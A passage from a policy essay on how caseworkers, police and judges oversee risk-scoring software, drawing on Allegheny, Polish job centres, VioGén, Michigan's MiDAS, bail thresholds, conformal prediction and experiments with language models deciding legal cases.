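Comparing the second and third rows, the researchers conclude that workers removed more than half of the disparity the tool would have produced alone. The tool would also have sent more families to investigation overall, which could explain part of the difference. But a stricter cutoff probably would not have brought the disparity down to the workers' level. In the last row, the tool sends on only about a quarter of the children, and the disparity is still well above the workers' 7.1 points.

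The first row shows that the gap was almost the same before the county had a tool, so the workers seem mainly to have prevented the tool from widening it.

It is unknown whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate than the tool's. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time, and workers using it were right 46.5% of the time. With the corrected data, the workers were right 50.4% of the time and the tool 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear claim about accuracy. Accuracy is also hard to measure because an investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, which is one of the outcomes the tool predicts.

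A more recent field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), found that a tool can also correct its users' decisions. Child-protection workers who could see a risk score showed less racial disparity in their investigations of low-risk children than workers who could not. The score may have prompted workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The paper calls for research in places with different families and differently trained workers.

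### Why Polish counsellors changed so few profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. About a third fell into the third profile, which excluded them from most training and job programmes. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers, and could then change the profile the software produced.

Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They knew how to change them, since 49.3% had done so at least once. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each, so at that rate a counsellor would have changed one or two of their profiles.

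One reason was lack of time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Counsellors also had to write a justification if they changed a profile, but not if they left it alone. If writing it took five minutes, it would have nearly doubled the time spent on the person. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect the records. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

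These figures leave out much of what counsellors did, so they support Green less strongly than they seem to. People answered in their own words, and counsellors translated the answers into options on a form that they were advised not to show them. One question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, but these didn't include homelessness or a criminal record, which people often mentioned. For a homeless man, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if she thought employers wanted a home address, or "lack of job-search skills" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure he ended up in the third profile, whatever the software calculated.

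A counsellor could therefore influence the result without recording a change. This might help someone with a sympathetic counsellor, but the homeless man could not see which box his counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the profile. Training materials also treated the official power to change profiles partly as a way of catching dishonest claimants, telling staff they could use it when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers.

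The scheme ended because of pressure from outside the job centres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain the scoring rules. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in an official evaluation 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the scheme by December 2019. The ruling concerned the scheme's legal basis, so it did not establish how much time or freedom a human reviewer needs.

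### How Spanish police use VioGén

Spanish police officers use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a list of questions, the software calculates the risk of another attack, and the police choose protective measures to match. At the lowest risk levels, officers occasionally check on the woman discreetly.

Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater. But AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, gives the same figure and also found that only 35% of women knew their risk level. A woman who does not know the police rated her low-risk has no reason to tell them what they have overlooked.

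Agreement in 95% of cases could mean that officers do not think for themselves, or that the tool is usually right. Individual cases show that officers can err by accepting a score or by overriding it. *An algorithm told police she was safe* (The Star, 2024) recounts the case of Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her in Madrid in 2022 while their four children were at home. An officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions, and VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and her husband later killed her.

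In an earlier case the officers did override VioGén, but to the woman's disadvantage. It rated her risk as low, and they reduced the rating to "not appreciated", the level below, without further inquiries. In September 2020 Spain's National High Court held the interior ministry liable for the poor protection she received (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). The officers had used their own judgement, as oversight policies encourage, but they had no new information to base it on.

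The ministry has since stopped officers from lowering a low rating to "not appreciated". The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025*, signed in January 2025, established a new protocol for assessing risk. Together with the updated VioGén 2 system, it abolishes the "not appreciated" level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. The 95% figure predates this change, so it may not describe how officers use the system now.

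The dispute is now about the ratings. In October 2026 the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of the algorithms because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). That percentage doesn't show that the ratings are too low, because severe danger may be rare among reported cases. A better test would be how many of the women later attacked by their partners had low ratings. In November, Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to hand over records of technical faults in both versions of VioGén (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). Such records could matter to officers as well as journalists, because a score can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the statistical model, as Allegheny's fault shows.

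After studying dozens of murders and attempted murders, the ministry is also preparing another protocol, which the next government will have to introduce (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026). The new assessment will include digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026).

### Michigan's investigators and the averaged wages

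The Michigan case, unlike those of Poland and Spain, includes counts of wrong decisions made with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed benefits. In some cases MiDAS also made the decision and set the penalty, while the agency referred others to an investigator.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 of these fraud findings, leaving out those that people had already appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That comes to roughly 34,000 and 10,000 wrong findings. (A figure of 93% for the computer's errors, which the Ford School (2024) repeats, seems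 to come from an earlier, partial review.)

Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of those without it, but human involvement may not have caused the whole difference, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer. In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud.

An error rate of 44% is still terrible for a process that includes an investigator. Automation bias is one possible explanation, but the agency's own figures suggest another, which is that it averaged people's wages over a whole quarter. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. It had used this averaging in 72% of the reversed cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

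As in Australia's Robodebt scheme, averaging made people who had lost a job partway through the period appear to have worked while claiming. An investigator who opened such a file would have seen the same quarterly total, and the agency treated averaging as good evidence. To find the error, the investigator would have needed a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to supply.

The later reviewers did better mainly because the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging, so they reversed findings based on it unless an employer provided weekly figures. Other reasons accounted for about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases reviewed. More than half of those reversals happened because reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new.

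The agency stopped making computer-only fraud decisions in August 2015, and a federal settlement made its reforms binding in 2017 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman had collected unemployment benefits for about six months. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested online, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 the agency finally accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits.

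In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without due process. The court did not have to decide whether the state had done so. The state agreed to settle that October (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022), and a court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, whereas the system had wrongly accused around 40,000. Karl Williams, one of the three original claimants, had lost his claim because he missed a six-month deadline.

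### Who takes the blame

Green's second claim is that oversight requirements move responsibility from the leaders who choose a tool to the staff who use it. This did not happen in the Michigan and Spanish court cases. The Michigan judges held that the state can be liable for what its agents do, whether or not they were following a policy. The Spanish ministry was held responsible for officers who had reduced a risk level on their own initiative.

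The claim is more convincing inside an agency. Polish counsellors worried about their supervisors long before any court considered the scheme, and only those who changed a profile left a record that could be used against them. Accepting the software's profile was therefore the safe choice for them, even when it was wrong for the claimant. A later court order for the agency to pay does not remove that incentive.

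De-Arteaga and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they expected to answer for their decisions. The Polish counsellors may have behaved differently because they had to explain themselves only when they departed from a profile, and so had no reason to check one they accepted.

### What reviewers need

Polish counsellors formally had more freedom than Allegheny's call workers, who needed a supervisor's approval to close a mandatory case. Yet the counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, while the call workers closed 34% of mandatory cases. The two jobs are too different for an exact comparison, particularly as the county never expected its staff to follow every score. But the gap suggests that authority to depart from a tool has little effect if exercising that authority is slow or risky. The approval requirement in Allegheny cannot have been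 much of an obstacle, since workers obtained approval so often.

Independent information probably matters most. Call workers had heard the caller's account and could open the original records, so they could check a faulty score against other evidence. Michigan's investigators often had only the wage total that had produced the accusation. Having a second person review the same misleading figure adds little, however careful that person is.

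Reviewers also need time and some skill to use the information. Allegheny's workers had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well. This concern has become more pressing as welfare offices automate. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automated welfare, reports that caseworkers must regularly adapt to new systems while their tasks and responsibilities change. An office could preserve the skill by having staff assess some cases before they see a score, although this would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

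These cases provide the least evidence about the feedback condition, partly because of the same selective labels problem as in bail decisions. Spanish police find out when somebody attacks a woman they had rated as low-risk, but not when they protect a woman who was never in danger. The ministry can therefore use its study of killings to improve the questions in VioGén, but not to tell whether officers' changes to the ratings help. In Michigan, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. If the agency had sorted its earlier defeats by cause, it might have discovered the problem with averaging much sooner.

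*How context matters* (2025), a newer study of Poland, supports this emphasis on working conditions. It notes that earlier studies of oversight concentrated on people's cognitive limits, and finds that policy, the organisation, professional role and the technology also influenced whether Polish staff could supervise the software. Although this weakens Green's claim that people cannot supervise such software, it strengthens the case against laws that require them to do so without providing the means.

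Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool for important decisions, it should have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. Under this rule, Poland's ministry would have had to show that a person could check a profile in five minutes.

Such evidence is hard to collect in advance. Allegheny's came from an accident that the county was willing to disclose, and deliberately giving workers wrong scores in live cases would be unethical. An agency could instead give staff closed cases with altered scores and count how many of the alterations they catch. Staff might behave differently when no child is at risk, but a reviewer who misses most of the errors in a test is unlikely to catch them when other cases are waiting.

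Green also argues that if a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should repair it or stop using it, because the agency cannot rely on people to make up for the tool's faults. This is right for Michigan's averaging and for the Polish form's missing answer for homelessness, which the ministry could easily have added. But the argument does not cover obstacles that nobody has thought to list. An unemployed man with a problem that comes up once in 10,000 interviews would still depend on a counsellor who had time to ask about it and nothing to fear from changing his profile.

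## Designing tools that refer unusual cases to a person

A Polish counsellor responsible for 234 unemployed people had about 20 hours in total, or 5.2 minutes for each person. If the software had settled the clearest 70% of cases and referred the rest to the counsellor, the same 20 hours would have allowed about 17 minutes for each referred case. The difficulty is designing software that can identify which cases need a person's judgment.

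A tool could flag a likely exception in five steps:

1. It estimates the person's risk, with a range in which the true figure plausibly lies.
2. It compares that range with the threshold at which the agency would act against someone.
3. If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, the tool prepares a recommendation.
4. It runs further checks, such as whether it has seen enough similar people and whether other equally accurate models agree.
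5. If the range crosses the threshold or a check fails, the tool abstains. It sends the case to a person and gives the reason, so that the person knows what to look into.

### The detention threshold

Detention does more good than harm only above a certain risk, and the formula for that threshold follows from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will offend if the court releases him, *C_d* the cost of a needless detention and *C_m* the cost of a missed offence. Releasing him costs *p* × *C_m* on average. Detaining him costs (1 − *p*) × *C_d* on average, because detention is needless only if he would have stayed out of trouble. Detention is the less costly choice if

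(1 − *p*) × *C_d* < *p* × *C_m*

Adding *p* × *C_d* to both sides gives *C_d* < *p* × (*C_d* + *C_m*), so the court should detain him only if

*p* > *C_d*/(*C_d* + *C_m*)

If a missed offence is twice as harmful as a needless detention, the threshold is one third, the figure that *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) gives for the same ratio. If needless detention does no harm, the threshold is zero and the court should detain everybody. Imai and colleagues similarly find, in their analysis of the Wisconsin trial, that the harshest rule is best if harshness does no harm. According to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), for any given weighting of the two harms, the rule with the best overall result applies the same threshold to everyone, whatever their group.

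This formula leaves out the harm that jail does to someone who would have offended. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) counts the harm of detention for everyone in jail. Detention then always causes harm *C_d* and prevents an average harm of *p* × *C_m*, so the threshold becomes *C_d*/*C_m*. With the same two-to-one ratio, the threshold rises from 33% to 50%.

The stricter version seems better for bail, because the law presumes every defendant innocent and even one who would go on to offend can lose his job after three weeks in jail. Stevenson and Mayson (2022) conclude in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that even short periods in jail do grave harm. On their estimates, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk.

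### A case that straddles the threshold

Suppose a county decides that a missed offence is one and a half times as bad as a needless detention. Under the first formula, the threshold is 40%. The tool finds 50 past defendants with records like the shoplifter's. Police re-arrested 22 of them, or 44%. With so few cases, the estimate could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. The table compares him with two other defendants.

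| Similar past defendants | Re-arrested | Plausible range | Result at a 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 (10%) | 2% to 18% | Recommend release |
| 50 (the shoplifter) | 22 (44%) | 30% to 58% | Refer to the judge |
| 5,000 | 2,200 (44%) | 43% to 45% | Recommend detention |

The shoplifter's range crosses the threshold, so the tool makes no recommendation and the judge can ask why he missed court. The defendant in the last row has the same estimated risk but isn't referred, because the tool has enough data to estimate it precisely, even though 56% of people like him would not be re-arrested. These referrals protect people from the tool's lack of data (epistemic uncertainty), but not from the uncertainty that remains when the estimate is exactly right.

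The tool's recommendations also depend on the formula used to set the threshold. If the county counted the harm of jail for everyone it detained, the threshold would be 67%. All three ranges would be below that, so the tool would recommend release in every case.

### When the predicted offence is rare

Referral can help less with violent offences, which courts often have in mind when they consider detention, because these offences are rare and most flags for a rare offence are wrong. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how much better the tools would need to be, using the likelihood ratio, which is the share of future offenders a tool flags divided by its false positive rate.

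If police re-arrest 3% of released defendants for a violent felony, the odds of such a re-arrest are 3 to 97 before a tool flags anyone. A flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be correct half the time, and current tools reach roughly 2 to 6. A ratio of 4 raises the odds to 12 to 97, so a flag is correct 11% of the time. A court would then have to detain about nine flagged defendants to prevent one violent offence.

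Rescaling the scores cannot help, because everyone keeps the same risk ranking. Pollanen also shows, in a simplified model, that heavier policing lowers the accuracy a tool can reach. It adds arrests to the records of people who would not commit violence, which makes them harder to tell apart from those who would.

A tool based on these figures would recommend release for nearly everyone at a threshold of 40% or 50%, and would seldom have reason to refer a case. A judge who wanted to detain someone for fear of violence would need further evidence. To raise the probability of violence from 11% to 50%, that evidence would have to be about eight times as common among future violent offenders as among other defendants. Few facts from a bail hearing are likely to be that informative.

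### Abstaining and learning to defer

The PSA does not show how uncertain its scores are. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, criticise it for this and sketch an alternative called the Handoff Tree. It sorts past defendants into clusters through a series of questions, such as whether they are over 33 and how many hearings they have missed. If nearly everyone in a cluster came to court, the tool predicts that a new member will too, and gives an error rate. If the results in a cluster are mixed, it passes the decision to the judge.

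In an illustration by Faddoul and colleagues, one of the mixed clusters contains people under 33 with a single missed hearing, which describes the shoplifter. The judge would then ask why he missed the hearing. The researchers also want tools to separate people who flee from people who forget or cannot get to court, since a bus ticket could sometimes keep someone out of jail for months. But if a cluster is mixed because its members' behaviour is hard for anyone to predict, referring the case to a judge will not make the prediction more accurate.

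Learning to defer is meant to avoid this by comparing the tool with the person who would take over. Suppose that for a certain kind of defendant the tool is right 65% of the time and the judge 55%. An ordinary abstention rule might refer these cases to the judge because 65% is low, which would make the decisions worse. A system that has learned to defer would keep them and refer the cases in which the judge does better.

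*Predict Responsibly* (2017) tested both approaches on COMPAS data. The system that learned to defer adjusted to a biased human decision-maker by referring the two groups in the data at different rates. The system that only abstained could not adjust, because it did not factor in who would receive the case.

In a real court, the designer would need to know how accurate each judge is on each kind of case. The selective labels problem makes this hard to estimate, and judges differ greatly in how well they use overrides. A well-designed system might therefore send cases to some judges and hardly any to others, so a defendant's chance of a closer look would depend on which judge was sitting that day.

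An agency could also leave the prediction visible and add a warning when the prediction is uncertain. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) call this selective friction. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the tool puts the risk at 50%. This measure does not suit a court that uses a threshold other than 50%. If the court detains people whose risk is above 20%, its closest decisions are about people near 20%, but an entropy rule would be more likely to flag someone at 50%, for whom the decision is clear.

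### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single forecast with a list of possible outcomes. Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021), in *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, demonstrated it on the records of 102,555 people who began probation in a large American city between 2009 and 2013. Over the next two years, each person had no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or an arrest for a violent one. A simple version of the method works like this:

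1. Train a model on half of the records.
2. For each person in the other half, look up the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. Find the value that about 90% of these probabilities reach or exceed. Suppose it is 25%.
4. For a new person, list every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%.

If new people come from the same population as the old ones, at least about 90% of the lists will contain the true outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces longer lists.

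Kuchibhotla and Berk give the example of a man with a 45% chance of no arrest, a 42% chance of a nonviolent arrest and a 13% chance of a violent one. Ordinary software would forecast no arrest, although a nonviolent arrest is almost as likely. With the 25% cutoff, his list would contain both outcomes, which is a good reason for an officer to look at his case. A list with two outcomes does not always need a referral. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) points out that a felony arrest and a misdemeanour arrest, for example, may lead to the same decision.

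The ordinary forecasts in the probation data were often wrong. The model predicted a violent arrest for 8,914 people, and 69% of them had none. This error rate was partly deliberate, because the researchers had set the model to weight a missed violent offender five times as heavily as a false alarm about someone who would have no arrest. These figures give a likelihood ratio of 4.7, within the range that Pollanen gives for current tools.

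The 90% guarantee is an average and does not apply to each person. Suppose 900 people have common kinds of record and 100 have unusual ones. If the lists are right for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, they are right for 900 of the 1,000 people. The guarantee holds, even though the lists are wrong for 55 of the 100 people with unusual records.

Designers can aim for 90% within particular types of offender, but Kuchibhotla and Berk note that this guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning the method approaches 90% as the data grow. No method can extend the guarantee to each individual without further assumptions about how risk varies with the recorded facts, because the data may contain only one person with a given combination of facts, and one outcome is not enough to determine a probability.

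In bail cases, a court can calibrate the lists only on people it released, so the guarantee does not hold for the kinds of people it usually detains.

### Unfamiliar people and disagreeing models

A tool can also check whether its data include people like the defendant. It measures how far his recorded facts are from those of the nearest past cases and abstains if the distance is unusually large. This could flag a man whose record is so long that judges have hardly ever released anyone like him.

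Referring cases that look unlike the training data would not have caught the misleading scores that Native American defendants in Pennington County received for their risk of missing court. A defendant there could have had the same age, charges and missed hearings as thousands of people in the training data. Those facts were related differently to coming to court in Pennington County, and a county can discover such a difference only by following what happens to its own defendants.

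Cen and Raghavan point out that every data-driven rule has a different set of exceptions, and that adding one record to the training data can sometimes change a model's predictions completely. So, as another check, an agency could train several equally accurate models and refer a case to a person when the models' predictions differ. Researchers call such differences predictive multiplicity.

Suppose two models are each right about 65 of the same 100 defendants. They never disagree if they make the same 35 mistakes, but they disagree about 70 people if none of their mistakes overlap. Those 70 people's results then depend on which model the county happened to buy. Real pairs of models will usually fall somewhere in between.

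Other methods are about as accurate as COMPAS, including the four-input model that Justice Abrahamson cited. Faddoul and colleagues report an experiment in which people with no legal expertise had a median accuracy of 64%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. A defendant would want to know how often these methods would disagree about him, but we cannot tell that from their similar overall accuracy.

When good models disagree about someone, that is a sound reason to refer the case to a person. Agreement is a weaker reason not to refer it, because models trained on the same records have the same gaps. If none of the records include the reason for a missed hearing, ten models can agree about the shoplifter and all be wrong.

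### What courts and agencies have adopted

Most of these methods exist only in papers. The Handoff Tree is a draft design, researchers tested learning to defer on old data, and the conformal lists were a demonstration for a probation department considering a new tool. Like Pennsylvania's parole board, that department had already gone beyond simple sums. It had used random forests, a more advanced machine-learning method than the PSA's, since 2007, but its working tool still gave each person a single forecast.

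The British model for benefit advances and Amsterdam's Smart Check welfare pilot both referred cases to a person, but they selected claimants who looked suspicious rather than those the model was unsure about. Under such a system, an honest claimant with unusual circumstances may get no human attention, or get it only as a suspect.

The nearest equivalents in public use are simpler. Germany's free-text field lets taxpayers refer their own cases to a person. In Wisconsin, reports with COMPAS scores must carry warnings about the tool's limits, and Sargeant and colleagues compare these warnings to selective friction. But every report carries the same warnings, so a judge cannot use them to tell which defendants' scores are least reliable.

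### Staff time and unequal referral

A referral is useful only if somebody has time to review it. Suppose a court hears 10,000 bail cases a year and the tool refers a quarter of them for another 20 minutes each. That takes about 830 hours, or half of one full-time post. If the designers demand more certainty before the tool may make a recommendation, the ranges widen and more cases cross the threshold. If the tool refers 60% of cases, the court needs 2,000 hours. If the court has only 830, each person referred gets about eight minutes or waits in jail for a longer hearing.

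An experiment at the probation department offers some evidence that agencies can safely free up staff time. The department randomly assigned 1,559 people with low predicted risk to either standard or lighter supervision. Under lighter supervision, each officer handled about 400 people instead of 150, and office visits fell from 4.5 a year to 2.4. Re-arrest rates were effectively the same. The department then adopted lighter supervision for people it predicted would not be arrested, and used the freed time to supervise those it predicted would be. A court could use time freed in a similar way for uncertain cases, though nobody has tested that.

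Referral rates can also differ between groups. A tool with less data on women or ethnic minorities will often be less certain about them and refer them more often. Sargeant and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions could amount to indirect discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. People in the group referred more often would wait longer and get less consistent decisions, because more would depend on the individual official.

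The agency could defend the practice as a proportionate way of reducing errors. It would need evidence that officials do better than the tool in the cases it refers, which few agencies have. Sargeant and colleagues think a warning is legally safer than withholding the prediction, because everyone then goes through the same process. But they are unsure whether warnings improve decisions. A judge who sees that a low-risk prediction is uncertain may simply detain the person, and Angelova and colleagues' results give little reason to expect better. (*Unequal Uncertainty* describes that research as being about lenders, but it was about bail judges.)

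Whether more referrals are a disadvantage depends on what the referred person has to say. The shoplifter wants a judge to look at his case because he has a letter, but a referral would only delay someone whom the tool would have recommended for immediate release. An agency could find out which case is more common by recording, for each group, how long referred people wait and how often their results improve.

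### Language models as readers

None of the checks described so far can detect a fact that is missing from the data. If 5,000 past defendants had the shoplifter's exact record, the range around his risk would be narrow, the models might well give similar estimates, and his case would not look unusual. The tool would rate its estimate as reliable even though the estimate did not take into account the hospital letter in his lawyer's bag.

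The simplest use of a language model would be to search such letters for statements that might matter but that the tool's inputs do not cover, and send those passages to the judge. The model would not have to decide whether the excuse is true or good enough. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) explored something similar in child welfare. It combined language models with software that groups text by topic, and found that the combination could identify clients' circumstances in large amounts of unstructured text. It proposed that workers use this method to explore files, including rare and severe cases that they might otherwise misjudge.

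Such a reader might respond to how a letter is written as well as to what it reports. An agency could test for this by changing details about the writer while keeping the facts the same. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) applied this kind of test to 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits.

Having a model decide the whole case is a bigger step. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal concerned a senior officer convicted of helping an allied army commit war crimes. They varied whether an earlier judgment supported the conviction and whether the officer was sympathetic. In one version he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the tribunal. His attitude was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

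GPT-4o followed the earlier judgment and ignored the officer's attitude, while the human judges did roughly the opposite. When the earlier judgment supported conviction and the officer was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but only 40% of the judges did. Even when Posner and Saran told the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, it gave the sympathetic officer no advantage.

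Law students had decided the case much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran infer that the model was a worse judge than the professionals, since hardly anyone would prefer students as judges. Their inference is not very convincing, because they assume that experience made the judges better at this task. It may only have made them more willing to depart from the law.

Newer models gave more varied results. In eight further tests with the full documents, three showed more leniency towards the sympathetic officer and one showed less. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed subtle details because it read summaries of the longest documents, but they also say that it read the documents containing the details about the officer in full. A simpler conclusion is that models differ, so the choice of model could determine whether a personal circumstance affects the decision.

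Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. GPT-5 had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident, as 61 federal judges had. One state's law capped the injured woman's award at $250,000, and the other's allowed the full $750,000. GPT-5 reached the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, compared with 52% for the judges. Only some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

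Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate exceptions. The judges leaned against applying the cap, using it in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%. The file described severe injuries, so some judges may have been avoiding a result they thought unjust. In half of the versions, the law was also a flexible standard, which gave judges some room to disagree with the expected answer.

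These results suggest that a current model would handle exceptions well when the law clearly provides for them. A hospital stay is a legally relevant excuse, unlike the officer's remorse, so a model that follows the law closely should take it into account. The same model would probably have confirmed the benefit cap for Sharon Pantellerisco, because the regulations gave her no exemption. A human judge might have stretched the rule to help her. But when judges follow the law about half the time, someone with a good legal claim also has a fair chance of losing.

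Neither experiment tested whether a model can find a decisive fact in a long file when nobody has pointed it out, or how much weight it would give to a vague plea for mercy. Posner and Saran suggest letting models decide minor disputes that depend on mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the decisions. They also report that judges and arbitrators already use general-purpose models in their work, so the models are in use before there is enough evidence about how they perform.

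### Exceptions already in the rules

An agency can also write exceptions into the software in advance, as some American landlords do. For research published in 2026, Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon interviewed 88 people involved in leasing decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Nearly all the landlords overlooked some problems in applicants' records, because insisting on perfect records would have left flats empty. Small landlords often rang the applicant to ask what had happened. Large landlords used screening software and had to decide beforehand which kinds of problem it would ignore. Kiviat calls these "systematic exceptions", because each one covers a category of people.

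Both kinds of landlord were more forgiving when they thought applicants were not to blame or had changed. The software commonly ignored medical debt, for example. After the 2008 financial crisis, landlords became more lenient about foreclosures once people had come to blame predatory lending for the foreclosures.

Unlike help from a sympathetic official, a systematic exception reaches everyone with medical debt without their having to know about it, ask for it or tell a stranger about an illness. But it covers only problems that the people writing the rule recognise and can identify in the data. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, reports that large landlords made no exception for past evictions, because the software could not excuse blameless tenants without also excusing the worst ones. Small landlords could excuse even a serious criminal record if the applicant's explanation persuaded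 them.

Sometimes a tool's categories make an exception impossible. CrimSAFE, a program that screens tenants' criminal records, puts some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism. A landlord therefore cannot exclude vandals without also excluding people who were in those accidents, according to *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*.

A tenant whose circumstances the rules don't cover may have nobody to appeal to. Fortune (2024) reports that one applicant, Louis, sent references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The management company, which used the SafeRent screening service, replied that "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome". The references were strong evidence that she would pay her rent, but the company's policy gave it no way to use them.

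The people who write these exceptions are mostly executives of large landlords and screening companies, along with the programmers who choose the categories. Ari Waldman, in a Jotwell review, notes that they rely on familiar stories, such as the graduate struggling with student loans, which tends to favour people like themselves. Public agencies face the same risk, since an official who has always had a car may not think to add a field for a cancelled bus.

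Courts and welfare agencies could draw on a wider range of experience by letting defence lawyers and claimants propose exceptions, and by publishing the ones they adopt. They could also learn from referrals. Virginia's sentencing guidelines now include remorse as a ground for leniency, and a bail court could similarly count the reasons judges accept for missed hearings. If hospital stays come up every month, the court can add a field for them, so that the next defendant with a hospital letter will not need to persuade anyone. A defendant who missed court to look after a neighbour's child would still need a judge, because his reason may never come up often enough to get its own field.
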